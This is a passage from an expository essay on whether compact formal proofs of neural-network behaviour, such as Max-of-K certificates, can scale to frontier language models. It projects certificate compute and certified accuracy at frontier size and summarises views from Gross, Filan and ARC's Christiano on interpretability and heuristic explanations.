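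The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't necessarily contain simpler computation than a dense network. Korznikov and colleagues cite research that found the experts' neurons still respond to many unrelated inputs, and Cammarata found about as many understandable neurons in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the network had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. A certificate would then have to prove less about the experts and more about the mechanism that chooses them. Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with experts, which might allow more nonzero weights in total without mixing unrelated computations.

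## Extrapolating from toy models to frontier systems

The crosscoder certificate for a four-layer language model is vacuous, so forecasts for frontier systems (the most capable current models) have to start from even simpler networks. The Max-of-K formulas show that the computation a certificate takes can grow more slowly than exponentially and still exceed the computation needed to train a frontier model. They give little indication of how tight such a certificate would be. The lead researcher on those proofs does not expect compact proofs about today's models, but he thinks they could be possible if developers change the models.

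### The formulas at frontier size

Suppose that a one-layer Max-of-K network had a vocabulary of 128,000 and read a million tokens at once. The cubic and sub-cubic certificates would then take about

$$v^3K^2 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{27} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^2K^2 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. Enumeration would take about $10^{5.1\text{ million}}$, so both certificates save nearly all of its 5.1 million digits.

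The training compute of current models is a more practical measure. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on Anthropic's models, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that most of them used no more than $10^{26}$ operations. Vladimir Nesov replied that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 but perhaps not the largest, and guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per training token gives about $9 \times 10^{24}$.

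| Training run | Operations | Cubic certificate, relative to training | Sub-cubic certificate, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | 220 times | 1/600 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to $10^{26}$ | at least 21 times | at least 1/6,000 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 4 times | 1/30,000 |
| Anthropic's next, larger model (guess) | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.4 times | 1/90,000 |

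These ratios are probably too low, because growth formulas leave out constant factors. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, the operation counts were roughly ten times what the formulas give. With that factor, checking the cubic certificate for a one-layer network with no MLP would take about 40 times as much compute as training Grok 4.

Growth in compute might not make these certificates easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 8.5-fold in the 16 months between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro. DeepSeek's context length $K$ grew 6.4-fold in that time, which makes a certificate proportional to $K^2$ about 41 times longer. Checking would shrink relative to training compute only if context length grew by less than a factor of about 2.2 a year.

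The certificate would also be far larger than the model. A one-layer network with V4-Pro's width would have about 9 billion parameters, most of them in its positional embeddings. Even without the extra factor of ten, the cubic certificate would take about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per parameter, compared with about 60,000 at $K=20$.

But these are the lengths of particular proofs, and shorter ones may exist. The factor $K^2$ arises because the certificate tries every number $c$ of smaller tokens and computes a softmax over all positions each time. If a proof instead assumed the worst possible effect of position, the head's contribution to a wrong answer's lead would be a ratio of two linear functions of $c$. Such a ratio only rises or only falls as $c$ grows, so solving one equation would show which values of $c$ pass the test. The proof would then take about $v^3 + v^2K$ operations,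 or $2 \times 10^{16}$, a hundred billion times fewer. The bound would be looser, but perhaps only slightly if position matters as little as it does in the small networks.

### Projecting the certified accuracy

The cubic certificate's average bound falls from 95.3% at $K=4$ to 88.4% at $K=20$, or about three percentage points per doubling of $K$. If it kept falling at that rate for the 15.6 doublings from 20 to a million, the certified accuracy would be about 42%.

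Other curves fit the same data about as well. If each doubling removes the same fraction of the bound instead of the same number of points, 53% remains at a million tokens. If the uncertified share grows as a power of $K$, the bound reaches zero at around $K=930$. Both curves are drawn through the results for $K=4$ and $K=20$, and both come within one point of the averages for $K=5$ and $K=10$. Four values of $K$ are too few to distinguish between these outcomes.

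The 42% figure also depends on the vocabulary staying at 64. In the one experiment with a larger vocabulary, doubling it to 128 lowered the bound by 3.2 points. Reaching 128,000 from 64 takes 11 doublings. If each had the same effect, the bound would fall by another 35 points, to about 7%. That rate comes from a single comparison, in which the width stayed at 32.

A bigger problem is that the task changes with scale. In the experiments, sequences had at most 20 numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 64. The highest number in the vocabulary appears in only 27% of random 20-number sequences. In a random sequence of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, each token appears about eight times on average. The highest token appears in 99.96% of such sequences, so a network that ignored its input and always output that token would be nearly perfect.

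This change would make the sub-cubic certificate, which had looked practical to compute, nearly useless. The certificate counts a sequence as an error if its second-largest number is too close to its largest. At frontier size, only about 0.04% of sequences lack the number just below their largest. Even if the certificate rejects only the sequences that contain that number, it can't prove an accuracy above roughly 0.04%.

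The cubic certificate could fail too. It tests sequences in which all the smaller numbers are identical. If attention fell off at the rate found in the four-number models, a million copies of a number nine less than the largest would get nearly twice as much attention as eight copies of the largest. The network would probably fail this test for each of the nine numbers just below the largest, and almost every random sequence contains at least one of them. The certified accuracy would then be close to zero, although the network might do well on actual random sequences. Training on longer sequences might prevent this by making attention fall off faster, but the experiments stop at $K=20$.

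Gross and colleagues did not vary depth or width, so fitting a curve to their results can't show how tightness changes with either. They also already understood the networks' algorithm.

### What a frontier model adds

Besides accumulating errors, additional layers mix information across positions, which also lengthens certificates. In the Max-of-K proof, each token's contribution depends only on the token and its position. After one attention layer, every position also contains information about earlier tokens, so changing one token can change the next layer's input at many positions. The argument that reduces every sequence to a few pure ones no longer applies. Splitting the network into separate paths, the proof's first step, also becomes harder. With one attention head per layer and no MLPs, the number of paths from input to output doubles with each layer, from 2 in a one-layer network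 to $2^{61}$, or about two quintillion, in a 61-layer network.

MLPs add on/off cases or interactions between features, which lengthen the certificate unless the proof can use a symmetry like the one in modular addition.

Normalization can both help and hinder compact proofs. It divides the activations by their typical size, which keeps them in a known range and limits how large an error can become. But it also mixes the paths, because every path affects the size by which all of them are divided. If $r$ is the smallest typical size that any input can produce, normalization can multiply an error by up to $1/r$. A proof that establishes only $r \ge 0.1$ must allow for a tenfold increase at each normalization step, until the bound reaches the limit of the range. A tighter bound requires a longer analysis of which inputs produce small activations.

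The right answer to every Max-of-K input is the largest number, but no formula gives the right continuation of every text, which limits what a theorem about a language model can state. Filan raised this as a separate obstacle to proofs about large models, but Gross considered it much less of a problem than proof length. He argued that a sufficiently compact proof of even a weak stand-in for safety would show which parts of the model matter for that stand-in, and he hoped these would be the same parts that matter for safety itself.

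Filan objected that a good bound on training loss wouldn't rule out answers that look good but aren't. Gross returned to the idea of a second model that judges the outputs over a much broader set of inputs. Understanding why outputs look good to the judge would then help researchers find the ones that aren't. This makes the theorem more useful but the certificate longer, since the certificate has to cover more inputs and the computation of both models.

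Frontier models also take their own output as input. A 61-layer model runs 10,000 times to generate 10,000 tokens, so a proof about the finished answer may have to track errors through 610,000 layer computations. Choosing a token at each step helps because it removes errors too small to change the choice. But if the model chooses at random among likely tokens, the proof has to cover all the possible choices or bound their probabilities.

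Some claims can be proved without this extra length. If a certificate proves that no input within the context window leads to a dangerous next token, it already covers text the model wrote itself. A bound on average performance over uniformly random inputs doesn't carry over, because generated text is far from uniformly random.

Some of the work on toy models carries over. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding errors in Max-of-K had seemed specific to that task but later worked in the proofs about modular addition and group operations. He expects them to apply to nearly any architecture built on matrix multiplication. By his account, almost all of each toy proof deals with errors. In the group-operation study, analyzing the idealized network takes very little computation, while bounding its difference from the real one takes about as much as running the network several times.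 Researchers can therefore reuse methods for the longest part of a proof, but that part is also the most likely to grow with depth and width.

### Does generalization imply short certificates?

Gross expects some compression in general because a network that generalizes must treat new inputs like ones from its training data, and so ignore many differences between inputs. A proof can then handle similar inputs together.

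A counting argument supports the first step. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights hold about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Storing a separate yes-or-no answer for every possible input would take about $10^{5.1\text{ million}}$ bits. The network therefore can't treat every input separately, and many inputs must share computation.

How much a proof can be shortened depends on how many inputs it can treat as a single case. Suppose every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 has one interchangeable partner, such as the same word with a capital letter. Treating each pair as a single token divides the number of million-token inputs by $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but this only shortens that number from about 5.1 million digits to 4.8 million. To get down to a trillion cases, about the number of parameters in a frontier model, a proof would have to merge inputs that differ in almost every respect.

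Each merger of two tokens also needs a proof. In a one-layer network, the checker can compare the tokens' table entries. In a deep network, it has to show that the difference between the tokens never grows large enough to change the answer, whatever the surrounding text. Good performance on new text suggests that this usually holds, but a certificate has to cover the exceptions too.

Even perfectly shared computation doesn't guarantee a short proof, and hash functions are one example. The four-number Max-of-K models generalize almost perfectly, but their cubic certificate takes thousands of operations per parameter.

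Gross also doubted that a proof as short as a single run of a Max-of-K network could establish much. He told Filan that the best proof of that length may just run the network on one input, which certifies only that one answer. He believes there is a theoretical limit on how good a bound a proof of a given length can achieve, and that this limit keeps the shortest proofs far from a perfect bound. Generalization is therefore a good reason to expect proofs shorter than checking every input, but it provides little support for expecting proofs as small as the model.

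### What researchers expect

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. They think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself scales, because a short proof requires a detailed and accurate account of how the network works. They don't claim to have solved that problem. They see proofs mainly as a way to measure progress on it, because difficulties in the proof expose gaps in researchers' understanding.

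This makes them cautiously optimistic about tightness. Unless a model can be compressed without loss, a shorter proof will usually give a weaker bound, however good the explanation. But they expect bounds to improve as interpretability tools become more accurate.

The claim that difficulties in proofs are difficulties in understanding probably doesn't hold for every kind of theorem. Researchers could fully understand a network that checks solutions to a puzzle and still have no short proof that it rejects every input. Better interpretability would help most where proofs are long because of unexplained errors, as they are in Max-of-K.

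Gross was more specific in the interview with Filan, who asked whether to expect compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1. Gross said no for models as companies deploy them. He expected a proof to amount to running the model on the data and merging a few extremely similar cases. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs if developers are willing to change a model to fit the available explanation, though it would take a lot of work. He thought developers might do this where the stakes are extremely high.

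The two forecasts are compatible because altering the model removes parts of the computation that a proof would otherwise have to bound. The second is harder to test with current evidence because the altered networks with the clearest circuits so far are either small or take far more compute to train.

Researchers also had to write each toy proof by hand, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes as the main bottleneck to scaling. Its crosscoder procedure would in principle remove this bottleneck, but useful bounds would also require a better way to break the network into parts.

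ARC has approached scaling as a question about search. Paul Christiano's essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (ARC, 2022) considers whether training could find explanations of a model's behavior at the same time as its weights. These explanations would be heuristic arguments, which produce estimates instead of guaranteed bounds. Given a formal definition of explanations and an efficient way to check them, finding them becomes a search problem like training.

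Christiano began with the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. For example, 175 billion numbers would be enough to explain why GPT-3 links the words "happy" and "smile". An exhaustive search would then find the explanation at least as quickly as it would find the model. If training instead improves the model in small steps, the argument requires that each update to the explanation be no larger than the corresponding update to the weights. Christiano thought gradient descent could plausibly work in the same way, but did not show that it does.

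He then gave a counterexample to the starting assumption. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in how the grid develops might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rule. In general, there is no limit to how much more complicated such an explanation can be than the rule.

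Christiano responded that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often enough. A small moving pattern called a glider, for instance, sometimes arises from random cells. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation should therefore find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. This led to a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model.

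The original hope would limit an explanation of a frontier model to roughly $10^{12}$ numbers. The weaker conjecture limits its length only by the computation needed to train and run the model, and training alone takes around $10^{26}$ operations. An explanation could therefore be far larger than the model and still be feasible for a developer to compute. Christiano wrote that he had neither a strong argument that explanations can always be found efficiently nor a convincing counterexample.

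In 2026, Christiano became ARC's executive director again and set out its current position in *Returning to ARC*. The first of the two bets behind the research is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behavior of a model with trillions of parameters. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have studied.

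The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained many phenomena by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain the more complicated behaviors it finds. Christiano calls this a bold hypothesis about how the two kinds of work scale, and puts its chances at "less than 50-50". The historical evidence is limited, since people working by hand may have mostly noticed phenomena simple enough to explain. ARC's estimates also become less accurate with depth, even for random networks.

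Even if ARC's approach succeeds, it would produce estimates rather than certificates. ARC's most ambitious goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models and answering questions that random sampling can't answer. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving them before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
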